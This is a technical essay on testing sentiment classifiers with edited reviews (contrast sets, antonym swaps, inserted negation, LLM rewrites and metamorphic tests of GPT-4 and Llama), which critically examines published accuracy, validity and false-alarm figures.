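BERT classified 93.8 percent of the original reviews correctly, and 84.2 percent of the experts' revisions. Gardner and colleagues used the same training data as the crowd study, in which BERT reached a similar 93.2 percent on originals after training on 19,000 reviews. If they trained on those 19,000 reviews, the experts' revisions were somewhat harder than the crowd's, on which BERT had scored 88.3 percent.

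The revisions weren't much harder for people to label. Team members who hadn't written them labelled at least 100 originals and their revisions, and got 94.3 percent of the originals and 93.9 percent of the revisions right. A sample that small could miss a real difference of a few points, and these readers knew the project well. But unclear revisions are unlikely to explain most of BERT's drop.

Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model labels every text correctly, including the original. BERT's consistency was 77.8 percent. Consistency is stricter than accuracy, because a model that labels every horror review negative gets half the texts in such pairs right but never both texts in a pair.

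### A wrong label is not a wrong direction

None of these figures is a rate of directional violations. Suppose a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 gives a glowing review 0.95 and its negative revision 0.60. The revision gets the wrong label because its score is still above the cutoff, but the score fell by 0.35, so the directional rule holds. If the classifier instead gives a glowing review 0.30 and its negative revision 0.45, the score rises by 0.15, which violates the rule, even though the revision gets the correct label.

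Labels alone show the direction only when both are right or both are wrong. If both are right, the score must have moved the right way. If both are wrong, the classifier has called the positive version negative and the negative version positive, so its score must have moved the wrong way. If $a$ is the accuracy on originals, $b$ the accuracy on revisions and $c$ the consistency, the share of these reversed pairs is

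$$1 - a - b + c$$

For BERT on the expert revisions this gives $1 - 0.938 - 0.842 + 0.778 = -0.002$. A share can't be negative, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly off or come from a slightly different set of reviews. If the figures are roughly right, BERT hardly ever reversed a pair. When it got a revision wrong, it had nearly always given both versions the same label, and only the scores could show whether its prediction had moved in the right direction but not far enough to change the label.

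We can infer much less from accuracy about the LSTM. The model mislabelled 20.7 percent of the originals and 44.3 percent of the revisions, so anywhere from 0 to 20.7 percent of the pairs could be reversed.

Comparing scores on these pairs would make an unusually clean directional test, because a review that readers agree has gone from positive to negative has clearly become more negative. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) came close to doing this with restaurant reviews. It started from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable and had workers change what each said about one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise). Five people then rated every version from 1 to 5 stars, so the study measured each edit's effect on readers instead of assuming it.

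For 99 percent of the workers' edits, most of the five raters agreed that the aspect now had the intended sentiment. But the edits were often large, clustering around 0.28 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete rewrite.

Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict the star rating and compared its average shift with the readers' average shift.

| Aspect | Complaint turned into praise: readers | Same edit: BERT | Praise removed: readers | Same edit: BERT |
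|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

Every average moves in the right direction, as do the four for removed complaints. BERT's predictions rise too much when praise for service or ambiance is added, but they still move in the right direction. BERT therefore follows the rule on average, though individual reviews could still violate it. If 90 reviews in 100 gained two stars and the other 10 lost one, the average change would still be +1.7. With readers' star ratings for both versions of each review, a tester could count the pairs in which the readers' ratings and the classifier's predictions moved in opposite directions.

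### Is it worth training on revisions?

The crowd study supports training on revisions with a fair comparison between two training sets of about the same size, one of 1,707 originals and their revisions and the other of 3,400 ordinary reviews. Models trained on the mixed set did far better on revisions, though BERT's accuracy on originals was 1.7 points lower. They also did better on other kinds of text in 14 of 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0 to 85.1 percent on Amazon reviews, from 79.3 to 82.9 on tweets and from 85.3 to 89.4 on Yelp reviews.

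However, revised reviews cost more than the same number of originals. Film reviews come with star ratings, so a developer can get thousands of labelled originals for free. With 19,000 originals in the training set, adding the revisions left BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews at 93.2 percent but cut its error rate on revised reviews from 11.7 to 6.1 percent. A company that only sees ordinary reviews would have gained little accuracy for its $3,250.

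*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports a more discouraging result from a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training on revised examples helped models handle new kinds of text, but no more than training on a similar amount of ordinary data, and it could make models worse on deliberately difficult examples. Models tended to improve more when the training data contained more varied word sequences. Minimal edits may have done no better than ordinary data because they repeat most of the original's wording.

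Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits for sentiment are simplistic and often unnatural. They cite *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) among works on how often such edits fail to make models more robust. Models trained on their own generated rewrites, which change much more of the text, did better on most tests outside film reviews than models trained on the crowd's revisions. Training on the crowd's revisions still worked better for other revisions written by people, perhaps because the two resemble each other.

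Recent results are favourable but less well controlled. When Wang and colleagues added human revisions to the training data in 2026, accuracy rose from 77.93 to 92.73 percent on original film reviews and from 50.09 to 91.26 percent on revisions. But the revisions also doubled the training data, and the comparison did not include a model trained on the same number of ordinary reviews. The baseline of 77.93 percent is also low, since BERT had reached 87.4 percent with 1,707 reviews in the crowd study, so almost any extra data might have helped. The quality of the revisions also matters. In *Macro* (2026), which concerns tasks other than sentiment, generated revisions from one source raised accuracy on both datasets, while those from a weaker source lowered it by 0.8 and 2.2 percent.

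These studies measure accuracy, so they don't show whether training on revisions reduces directional violations. It plausibly would for edits that change the label, because each pair teaches the classifier to score the positive version above the negative one. But the two versions in every pair have opposite labels, so no pair teaches the classifier how its score should change when someone adds an insult to an already negative review, which is where Google's service and RoBERTa went wrong.

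People may also not need to rewrite whole reviews. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) asked people only to identify the words that carry the sentiment, and a program replaced those words with their opposites. With about 50 such words, this method gave accuracy comparable to training on the 1,707 human revisions.

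## Edits made by program: antonyms, inserted negation and generated rewrites

A program can edit thousands of reviews in the five minutes a person takes to rewrite one. It can swap words for their opposites, insert "not", or have a language model rewrite the text. But nobody reads most of the results, so an edit that leaves the sentiment unchanged, or moves it the wrong way, can enter a test as if it were valid.

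### Swapping words for their opposites

When people picked the sentiment words, Wang and Culotta needed only about 50 of them. They also built a five-step procedure that finds the words automatically. In "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", it has to pick out "boring" but not "free", even though "free" is common in bad reviews of Kindle books.

1. Train a word-weight classifier on labelled reviews and list the words with large weights, positive or negative.
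2. Take a text containing one of these words and remove the word. Among texts with the opposite label, find the one that is most similar once it has also lost a listed word. BERT's internal representation of the two texts supplies the similarity score.
3. Keep the word if its best match scores above 0.95.
4. Look up its antonyms, and discard any whose weight has the same sign as the original word's. If none remain, try the antonyms of its synonyms.
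5. Replace every kept word in the training texts with an antonym and reverse each text's label.

"Fantastic film" and "Terrible film" get a perfect score of 1.00 because they are identical once the first word is removed. The removed word therefore very likely determines the label.

Human annotators agreed that 27 of the 32 words the program kept from the film reviews carry sentiment, as do 19 of the 23 it kept from the Kindle reviews. However, the program missed most of the sentiment words. The annotators had marked 80 among the heavily weighted words in single sentences from the film reviews, and 76 in the Kindle reviews.

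Wang and Culotta then added the edited texts to the training data. The table gives a word-weight classifier's accuracy, in percent, on ordinary reviews, then on reviews that people had revised to reverse the sentiment.

| Added to the training data | Film reviews | Kindle reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6 / 61.5 | 88.8 / 51.4 |
| Swaps of words the program found | 74.2 / 74.4 | 86.6 / 62.4 |
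| Swaps of heavily weighted words that people marked | 76.0 / 81.8 | 88.2 / 66.2 |
| Swaps of all the words that people marked (over 260) | 77.3 / 85.7 | 75.2 / 72.0 |
| Revisions written by people | 81.8 / 86.9 | not available |

On revised film reviews, the fully automatic swaps achieved about half the improvement that human revisions did, but they lowered accuracy on ordinary film reviews by 7.4 points. Wang and Culotta attribute this drop to unlearning associations that are misleading but still useful on ordinary reviews. That can't fully explain it, because human revisions weaken the same associations without lowering accuracy. Faulty swaps probably account for some of the loss.

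Howard and colleagues checked 50 of these swaps by hand, without seeing which method had produced each text or which label it was meant to have. Only 14 (28 percent) had changed the sentiment as intended. The standard was strict, because ungrammatical or nonsensical texts, such as one containing "racism was best", counted as failures.

The typical error is to swap a word that doesn't express an opinion about the film or product. One reviewer complains "it's amazing they had the guts" to call a film *Wuthering Heights*. The program changes "amazing" to "unimpressive", and the sentence is still a complaint. Another reviewer writes "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast" (a games console) and then raves about the game. Changing "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" makes the review more positive, but the program relabels it as negative. A directional test that used this label would fail a classifier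 for correctly raising its score.

The rule for choosing antonyms also makes the swaps useless for testing the classifier that supplied the weights. If a swap replaces word $t$ with antonym $a$, a word-weight classifier's total changes by

$$s(x') - s(x) = v(a) - v(t)$$

The program accepts only antonyms whose weight has the opposite sign, so this difference always has the intended sign. If the classifier wrongly gave "interesting" a negative weight, the program would never replace "boring" with "interesting", and the test would not reveal the mistake. Wang and Culotta made the swaps for training, where this matters less.

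### Inserting "not"

Inserting "not" looks simpler, since it requires no dictionary. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav did this to about 200 short reviews and ran them through a DistilBERT model trained on SST-2. Negation was supposed to reverse the label but did so in only 28.5 percent of cases. Three other edits were supposed to leave the label unchanged, and did so in 100 percent of cases for synonyms, 98.5 percent for typing errors and 96.5 percent for changes of word order. Karanam and Bhargav conclude that the model relies on words like "good" and gives too little weight to "not".

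The two printed examples of negated text are both malformed. One review begins "it's a bad thing when a movie has about as much substance" as its blooper reel, and the program turned this into "it's a not bad thing". A reader would probably take this as approval. The other edit produced "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence", which has no clear meaning. It could mean that the film isn't laughable or that some other film is.

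The two examples are also in the wrong table. In both, the model's label changed from negative to positive, as the stated rule requires, yet the paper lists them as violations. Perhaps whoever compiled the table searched for texts whose label had changed. Or the testing program may have counted every change of label as a failure, in which case 28.5 percent might be the share of labels that stayed the same. The paper's report that negation caused most of the violations fits both explanations, because the other three edits caused only about ten between them.

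If the figure is right, the label changed in 57 of 200 texts. If all 200 edits were valid, the model failed on 143 of them. If only 100 were valid, it failed on at least 43, and if 57 or fewer were valid, it might have made no mistakes. That last case is extreme, but the share of valid edits is unknown, and the two published examples give little reason to think it is high. Other evidence suggests that such models do much better on natural sentences. DistilBERT confidently classified "this movie was not bad" as positive in an earlier experiment, and BERT was right on over 90 percent of ordinary film-review sentences containing a negation. The 28.5 percent therefore supports only the narrow claim that this model usually kept its label when a program put "not" into a sentence. It doesn't measure how often the model misreads negation that people write.

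Negation changed the model's confidence by an average of only 0.0145, but this average doesn't show how far the predictions moved. The confidence score is for whichever label the model predicted, so a text that goes from 99 percent positive to 98 percent negative shows a change of only 0.01.

In one of the typing-error violations, the review says that two actors make "inspiring efforts to breathe life" into a "disjointed, haphazard script". The model called the review positive until a typing error in "breathe" changed the label to negative. Most readers would call the review critical, so the model was probably wrong before the edit and right after it.

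### Which way does "not" push?

Correct grammar would not fully solve the problem, because the direction of "not" depends on the words it covers, which linguists call its scope. It makes "good" more negative and "bad" more positive, and with a plain fact ("The hotel is not on the coast") the effect depends on what the guest wanted. To know which way an inserted "not" should move the score, a tester must first decide whether the words it covers are favourable, which is much the same judgement the classifier is supposed to make.

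The size of the effect is also uncertain. Suppose "good" scores 0.5 and "excellent" 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. If "not" reversed the sign, "not excellent" would score lower than "not good", which seems backwards. If it instead moved each score 0.7 towards the other end of the scale, "not good" would score −0.2 and "not excellent" 0.2. A hotel that is not excellent may well be decent, so the second rule seems closer to how people talk. Under that rule, a classifier that still labelled "not excellent" positive would fail a test that requires the label to change, but should pass a directional test, which only requires the score to drop.

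The scope of a negation can be unclear even in a short sentence. Karanam and Bhargav change "The movie was good and entertaining" to "The movie was not good and entertaining" and treat a positive prediction as a failure. But the edited sentence could mean that the film lacks at least one of the two qualities, or that it is bad but entertaining. Only "neither good nor entertaining" clearly denies both. All of these are more negative than the original, so the score should fall, but the label may not have to change.

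Inserting "not" into a longer sentence can make it more negative or more positive, depending on where the word goes. In "The waiter who ignored us was polite", changing "was" to "was not" makes the sentence more negative, but changing "ignored" to "did not ignore" makes it more positive. In some phrases, "not" doesn't negate anything. For example, "The room was not only small" suggests that more complaints are coming.

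Testers can avoid most of these problems by using short templates with a fixed place for the negation, as the CheckList tests did. The tests are then less realistic, because customers also write sentences that don't fit the templates.

### Rewriting the sentence

Howard and colleagues gave up on changing as few words as possible. Their program, NeuroCounterfactuals, writes a new sentence about the same things with the opposite sentiment. It first extracts phrases that identify the subject, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and leaves out opinion words. It then generates text with a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that has had further training on sentences of only the desired sentiment. The search for the best sentence $\hat{y}$ uses

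$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} (1 - C_j)$$

where $x$ is the opening kept from the original and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model gives to the new sentence. $C_j$ is 1 if the sentence includes the $j$-th required phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is a large penalty for each missing phrase.

One variant keeps only the first word of the original, and the other keeps the longest opening that a classifier rates as neutral. For the Dreamcast review, the second variant keeps the complaint about renting the console and the mention of finishing the game, but replaces "can't wait to buy it" with "can't recommend it". The resulting sentence is natural, and its sentiment has changed.

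In a hand check of 50 rewrites from each variant, 40 percent were valid when the rewrite kept one word and 46 percent when it kept a longer opening. Both figures are higher than the 28 percent for antonym swaps, but samples of 50 have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the ranking is uncertain. A firmer conclusion is that well over a third of the edits from every method failed.

Training on the rewrites still helped. Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sentences from film reviews, then added edits from different sources. With rewrites that kept a longer opening, accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 90.4 to 92.2 percent, compared with 90.9 for antonym swaps. On the experts' revisions of film reviews, it rose from 86.9 to 90.9 percent, compared with 89.7 for swaps. On ordinary film reviews, it fell from 93.2 to 92.7 percent for IMDb reviews but rose from 90.3 to 92.3 percent for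 SST-2 sentences. The rewrites outperformed the swaps on all eight test sets when each method supplied 2,203 edits.

Bad edits do more damage in a test. An existing classifier got 80.5 percent of the original test sentences right but only 56.8 percent of the rewrites, which makes the rewrites look like a hard test. But suppose that only 46 percent of them had really changed sentiment and the rest still deserved their old label. A classifier that was as good as before would then score

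$$0.46 \times 0.805 + 0.54 \times 0.195 \approx 0.48$$

Wrong labels could therefore explain the whole drop. Some of the rejected rewrites were merely ungrammatical, so the real effect of wrong labels is probably smaller. Howard and colleagues say that generated edits aren't reliable enough for evaluation and suggest labelling them by hand first.

### How researchers score an edit

Studies of generated edits usually report three things: validity, closeness to the original, and fluency. Validity is the share of edits that change the label. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, measure closeness as

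$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

where the edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. If an edit replaces two words in an eight-word review and we count in words, the closeness is 0.75. Another common measure uses a network to turn each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists.

Neither measure shows whether an edit changed the right words. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore use film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justify the label, and calculate the share of an edit's changes that fall inside those passages. An edit with seven of its ten changes in marked passages scores 0.7.

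In *iFlip*, Wang and colleagues measure fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean more fluent text. Howard and colleagues report it alongside edit distance, as the table shows.

| Source of the edits | Edit distance | Perplexity | Valid in hand check |
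|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 19.3 | not checked |
| Antonym swaps | 13 | 65.6 | 28% |
| Rewrites keeping a neutral opening | 48 | 12.7 | 46% |
| Rewrites keeping the first word | 89 | 14.1 | 40% |
| Rewrites with no required phrases | 97 | 4.6 | not checked |

The rewrites with no required phrases have by far the lowest perplexity but almost nothing in common with the original. They are probably bland sentences that are easy for a language model to predict. The revisions by people have higher perplexity than all three kinds of machine rewrite, more likely because perplexity is a flawed measure of fluency than because people wrote less fluently. Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) note in *SENSESHIFT* that real Yelp reviews have high perplexity because customers write things like "best best best food".

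### Language models as editors

Newer language models can make these edits from an instruction alone. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives a prompt for making the smallest change that would flip a Yelp review while keeping as much of its structure and meaning as possible. Its example changes "This restaurant is fantastic, the food was amazing!" to "This restaurant is terrible, the food was awful!" An antonym program could make this edit too, but a language model can also handle sentences where swapping in an antonym would fail. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a review that "allows us to hope" for a major career for a film-maker called Nolan. The model changed the opening to "Dashes any hope" and left the praise after it almost unchanged.

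Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models with between 1 billion and over 70 billion parameters. Each model labelled a text, edited it to reverse that label, and then labelled the edited text. Larger models reversed their own labels more often. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points across two tasks, sentiment analysis and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models also made more of their changes in the passages that people had marked. When prompted to name the key words first, models made smaller edits that matched those passages better but reversed their own labels less often.

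Asking for a minimal edit can sharply reduce validity. In an experiment on income data in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to change an input enough to alter their own prediction. They succeeded 97 percent of the time with no limit on the size of the change, but only 36 percent of the time when asked for the smallest one. More capable models weren't clearly better. Rows of income data are much simpler than reviews, so these rates may not apply to reviews, but the conflict between small edits and valid ones is the same.

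Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, asked people whether a language model's edits had worked. The original texts were WhatsApp messages from youth health groups in Nairobi, which mixed English, Swahili and the local slang, Sheng. GPT-4 wrote three versions of each message that reversed its sentiment and picked the best. Some messages needed only a small change, such as "I like your idea" to "I dislike your idea". Others needed new content, such as "Just tell me to stop embarrassing you" to "Just say it, so I continue praising you".

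Six annotators rated 50 of the edited messages on whether the sentiment had clearly flipped and whether the message sounded natural, giving 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their ratings averaged 0.79 for flipped sentiment and 0.68 for naturalness, while GPT-4's averaged 0.98 and 0.97. These messages are unusually difficult, since even the people who labelled the originals sometimes disagreed about their tone, but GPT-4 was also grading edits it had written and selected itself.

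### Making a complaint slightly worse

A directional test doesn't need the label to change. Turning a mild complaint into a harsh one would test the kind of text on which Google's service failed. Masoudian and colleagues built a system that can attempt such edits. It replaces one sentence in a review or story with a new one meant to match a chosen level of sentiment, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

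VADER, an automatic sentiment scorer, rates every sentence in the training texts. The system puts each rating in front of its sentence as a marker, hides 40 percent of the words and trains a network to fill them in. To edit a sentence, it changes the marker, hides the whole sentence and fills in new words one at a time, using the text on both sides.

The system is evaluated by the average gap between the requested sentiment level and the level VADER assigns to its output. VADER also produced the ratings the system was trained on. Masoudian and colleagues chose this measure for consistency, and it is a reasonable way to compare systems that all trained on VADER's ratings. They acknowledge that it is less fair to models that only received a prompt. The measure also can't show that readers find a sentence VADER scores at −0.6 harsher than one it scores at −0.4.

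Eight annotators also compared the system's sentences with those of its closest competitor in 100 texts, and preferred the system's for matching the requested sentiment. This shows which of the two systems came closer to that sentiment, but a directional test would need to compare the old sentence with the new one.

### When one classifier checks the edits for another

Automation saves little time if someone has to read thousands of edits, so researchers often use a classifier to check whether each edit flipped the sentiment. If a tester keeps only the edits that this classifier labels as flipped, and the classifier is also the model being tested, the model will get a perfect score because the filter has removed every edit on which it failed. Filtering with a different classifier that makes similar mistakes will hide some of the model's failures.

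Kalyvas and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can predict its own behaviour, so it was reasonable for them to treat an edit as valid if it changed the model's prediction. A test of sentiment instead needs edits that change what the text means to a reader. Both kinds of study report a "flip rate", so the two measures are easy to confuse.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far the two can differ. Five language models edited SST-2 sentences, each using two kinds of prompt. For this task and two others, 90 native English speakers labelled a sample of 45 edits from each combination of model and prompt. The share of edits they judged to have flipped the sentiment ranged from 42 to 73 percent across the ten sentiment samples. The table gives the averages over the ten combinations.

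| Judge | Average share of edits judged to have flipped |
|---|---|
| People | 58% |
| The model that wrote the edit | 85% |
| BERT, trained on SST-2 | 80% |
| RoBERTa, trained on SST-2 | 81% |
| Phi-4, no extra training on SST-2 | 86% |
| Mistral Large, no extra training on SST-2 | 79% |

Every automatic judge accepted far more edits than people did, though the comparison is rough. Some of the automatic rates can't have been calculated from samples of 45. People agreed with each other only moderately, and they had to choose between "positive" and "negative" even when an edit had left the text somewhere in between.

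Wang, Nguyen and colleagues recommend a judge that comes from a different model family and has had no extra training on the dataset. Across their three tasks, such judges came closest to people most often. The sentiment results alone are less clear, because one of the two judges of this kind was the closest to people and the other was the furthest from them. Matching the overall rate is also weak evidence of good judgement, since tossing a coin would give 50 percent, which is closer to the people's 58 percent than any automatic judge in the table. Mistral Large was also the least accurate of these four independent judges on ordinary SST-2 sentences, so some of its apparent caution may be error. A better comparison would check whether the judge and the people agree on each edit.

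Accepting invalid edits can make a good classifier look bad. Suppose a judge accepts 850 of 1,000 edits, but only 580 of the 1,000 really flipped the sentiment. At least 270 of the accepted edits are then invalid. A classifier that labels every text exactly as people do would keep its old label on those, and so appear to fail on at least 270 of the 850 edits, or about 32 percent.

A directional test can still use some incomplete rewrites, because a text that people still call positive may have become less positive. But an edit like "Fortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast" is still invalid, because it moves the sentiment in the wrong direction.

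Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the edits, whichever judge is used. Reading only the reported failures would expose false alarms but miss genuine failures that the judge had filtered out, so somebody should also read a sample of the rejected edits. For a directional test, readers should see both versions, without knowing which is the edit, and say which is more negative. At half a minute per pair, one person could check 200 pairs in less than two hours.

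## Large language models under automated tests

Google, Microsoft and Amazon built their services to rate sentiment, whereas a general language model such as GPT-4 does so only when prompted to. Prompting requires no labelled training data, but Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that a company with no labelled data for training usually has none for testing either. Tests that compare two answers from the same model don't need labelled data.

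Cho and colleagues ran what they describe as the most comprehensive set of such tests on language models. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations, programmed 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on three models: GPT-4 (a version from November 2023), Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, a retrained version of the open model Mixtral. The tests covered sentiment analysis and three other tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and naming the relation between two things in a text. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe the software in *LLMORPH*.

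About 18 percent of all tests failed. The failure rate was 25 percent for the 75,424 sentiment tests, which all used sentences from the film-review collection SST-2.

Cho and colleagues programmed 36 of the catalogue's rules, but not the one for added negative text or the one for negative sentences added one after another. The study therefore gives no failure rate for added complaints, and the 25 percent figure does not measure how often language models break the directional rule.

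### What the sentiment tests checked

About 25 of the 36 relations applied to sentiment, and the table shows the most relevant ones. Cho and colleagues publish failure rates by relation and by task, but not for each combination of the two, so only the first three rates in the table are for sentiment alone.

| Edit | What the output should do | Failure rate | Tasks included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change "." to "!" | Become stronger | 13% | Sentiment |
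| Add emphasising adverbs | Become stronger | 14% | Sentiment |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | Become stronger | 21% | Sentiment |
| Replace words with antonyms | Change | 27% | All four |
| Add negation | Change | 27% | All four |
| Remove keywords | Change | 39% | All four |
| Replace words with synonyms | Stay the same | 19% | All four |
| Paraphrase the text | Stay the same | 17% | All four |
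| Add keyboard mistakes | Stay the same | 21% | All four |
| Change nothing | Stay the same | 10% | All four |

Most of the other sentiment tests are invariance tests too. They swap, delete, shuffle or insert characters, add spaces, misspell words, imitate text-scanning errors, or translate the sentence into another language and back.

The first three tests are directional. Changing "dull" to "extremely dull" in a film review should lower the score, and changing "funny" to "extremely funny" should raise it. These tests failed 16 percent of the time on average. Excluding them, the sentiment tests failed about 26 percent of the time.

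Even these three are less clear-cut than adding an insult. An exclamation mark can make a complaint sound good-humoured ("The room was tiny!"), and capitals on every noun may look like a formatting error. The tester also has to know whether a stronger version should score higher or lower. If the software decides this from the model's first score, a model that scores a complaint as praise by mistake will then fail for correctly lowering its score on the stronger version. It is also unclear whether an unchanged score passes. The low failure rates suggest that it does, because replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark must often leave the score unchanged.

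Tests that only require the score to change can't detect a directional violation. Suppose a model scores "The food was good" at 0.7 and "The food was not good" at 0.9. The test passes because the score changed, even though it moved in the wrong direction.

SST-2 comes with labels, which Cho and colleagues used to check the models' answers on the original sentences. In 22 percent of the sentiment tests, the relation failed although the model's answer on the original was correct. In another 5 percent, the relation failed and the original answer was also wrong. (These add up to 27 percent, not 25, a small mismatch in the published tables.) The labels therefore make it possible to tell that in about four out of five violations, any error was in the answer to the edited text. In another 13 percent of tests, the relation held even though the original answer was wrong.

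By the same figures, the models got only about 81 percent of the original sentences right, whereas BERT had scored 92.7 percent on SST-2 years earlier. I doubt that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are that much worse at classifying film reviews. More likely, something goes wrong in matching a graded score to a label that can only be positive or negative.

### Turning an answer into a score

A language model answers in text, so the tester has to get its answers into a form that can be compared. The tester can ask for a label or a number. LLMORPH prompts the model for a continuous sentiment score and treats two scores as equal if they are within 0.1 of each other.

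The third way ignores the written answer and uses the probabilities behind it. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After a prompt ending in "The sentiment of this review is", the tester can take the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" and calculate

$$f(x) = \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid x)}{P(\text{positive} \mid x) + P(\text{negative} \mid x)}$$

This gives a finer score than a model that likes round numbers, but it works only if the provider releases the probabilities.

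The choice can determine whether a pair of texts counts as a violation. The table gives invented results for one model on one hotel review, before and after adding "The staff were rude."

| What the tester uses | Before | After | Result with a tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label | negative | negative | pass |
| A requested number from 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | pass, just |
| A requested number from −1 to 1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | violation |
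| Probability of "positive" | 0.02 | 0.09 | pass |
| The same probability as a logistic total | −3.9 | −2.3 | violation |

The second and third rows show the same rise, but a given tolerance is twice as strict on the longer scale. Cho and colleagues don't say which scale they ask for in their prompt, so it is hard to know how strict their tests were.

If a model gives scores in steps of 0.1 and the test's tolerance is also 0.1, many score changes will exactly equal the tolerance. Rounding error then determines whether they pass, because computers can't store most decimals exactly. In Python, 0.8 minus 0.7 comes out slightly above 0.1, and 0.9 minus 0.8 slightly below it, so a program that compares the difference directly with 0.1 would fail the first pair and pass the second. Setting the tolerance at 0.15 avoids this.

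The tester has to use the same prompt for the original and the edited text. Otherwise, a change in the score could come from the prompt instead of the edit.

### How many of the violations were real?

Cho and colleagues examined a sample of the violations, comparing the original and edited texts and the model's two answers for each. They judged 62 percent of the sample to be real failures.

The published accounts disagree about the size of the sample. The study's description of its method gives 967. Its introduction gives 937, a figure that both the LLMORPH paper and Terragni repeat. The sampling plan settles it in favour of 967. There were 108 combinations of task and relation, and the researchers drew three violations from each combination for each of the three models, which gives

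$$108 \times 3 \times 3 = 972$$

The total can fall short of 972 only if some combinations had fewer than three violations to draw from. A sample of 967 is missing five cases, and one of 937 would be missing 35. Only two relations, both about whether one sentence follows from another, had failure rates that round to zero. Even if neither produced any violations, they would account for only 18 missing cases.

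To correct a raw failure rate for false alarms, multiply it by the share of violations that are real. With $\lambda$ for the raw rate and $p$ for that share,

$$\text{real failure rate} = \lambda p$$

If 62 percent of the sentiment violations were real, the failure rate would drop from 25 percent to 15.5 percent, and the number of violations from about 18,900 to about 11,700.

This still counts invalid edits among the tests. Suppose 1,000 pairs produce 250 violations, of which 155 are real and 95 come from invalid edits, and another 55 pairs with invalid edits pass. Only 850 pairs then test the model properly, and it fails 155 of them, or 18 percent. To make this second correction, someone also has to read a sample of the tests that passed.

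However, the 62 percent is an average over four tasks and can't be applied directly to sentiment, where some of the false alarms have no equivalent. When models answered questions about a passage, 31 percent of the false alarms arose because the software treated two ways of saying the answer was unknown as different. In the task about relations between things, 24 percent arose because more than one answer was right, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II and Charles I. Sentiment scores are numbers, which are easier to compare, so the share of real failures should be higher.

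Some edits that are safe in question answering are less safe in sentiment analysis. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" doesn't change the answer to a question about buildings, but replacing "good" with a near-synonym such as "excellent" can rightly change a graded sentiment score.

Cho and colleagues sampled three violations from every combination, however many it had produced. This stops a few relations from dominating the sample, but it means that 62 percent isn't an estimate for all the violations together. Suppose one test produces 100 violations, of which 90 percent are real, and another produces 900, of which 40 percent are real. Sampling both equally gives an average of 65 percent, but only 45 percent of the 1,000 violations are real.

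Cho and colleagues report that between 0 and 70 percent of the failures were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. Excluding that share from the raw failure rate of 25 percent for sentiment analysis would leave a rate between 7.5 and 25 percent. They chart the results for each task but don't give an exact number for sentiment analysis.

The sample is also small for any single sentiment test. Putting words in capitals is one of the relations recommended to developers because it has a high failure rate and few false alarms. But it applied only to sentiment, so the recommendation rests on nine violations, three from each model. If six of the nine are real, the true share could plausibly be from about a third to nine in ten. A company that wants to correct its own failure rate for false alarms would do better to read 200 violations from the one test it cares about.

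### Asking about the same text twice

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it normally picks each word partly at random. Testers can remove this randomness by having the model always choose the most probable word, but Zheng and colleagues note that answers may still vary because of how the software and hardware do the calculation. A sentiment score can therefore rise after a complaint is added, even if the complaint didn't cause the rise.

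Suppose a model's score for the same text varies between calls with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two calls then has a standard deviation of $0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.07$. If the variation follows a bell curve, the second score will be more than 0.1 above the first about 8 percent of the time. A tester who ran 1,000 pairs with an edit that had no effect would find about 80 violations.

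To measure this, the tester can compute a same-input baseline by sending the original text twice and counting how often the second score exceeds the first by more than the tolerance. An invariance test needs a baseline that counts changes in both directions. In this example, that baseline would be about 16 percent.

The study by Cho and colleagues contains a baseline of this kind, although they don't present it as one. In the last row of the first table, the software changes nothing and expects the same answer, and 10 percent of these 11,206 tests failed. The average failure rate for all relations was 18 percent, but the rate for changing capital letters was also 10 percent, so some kinds of test hardly found more failures than sending the same text again.

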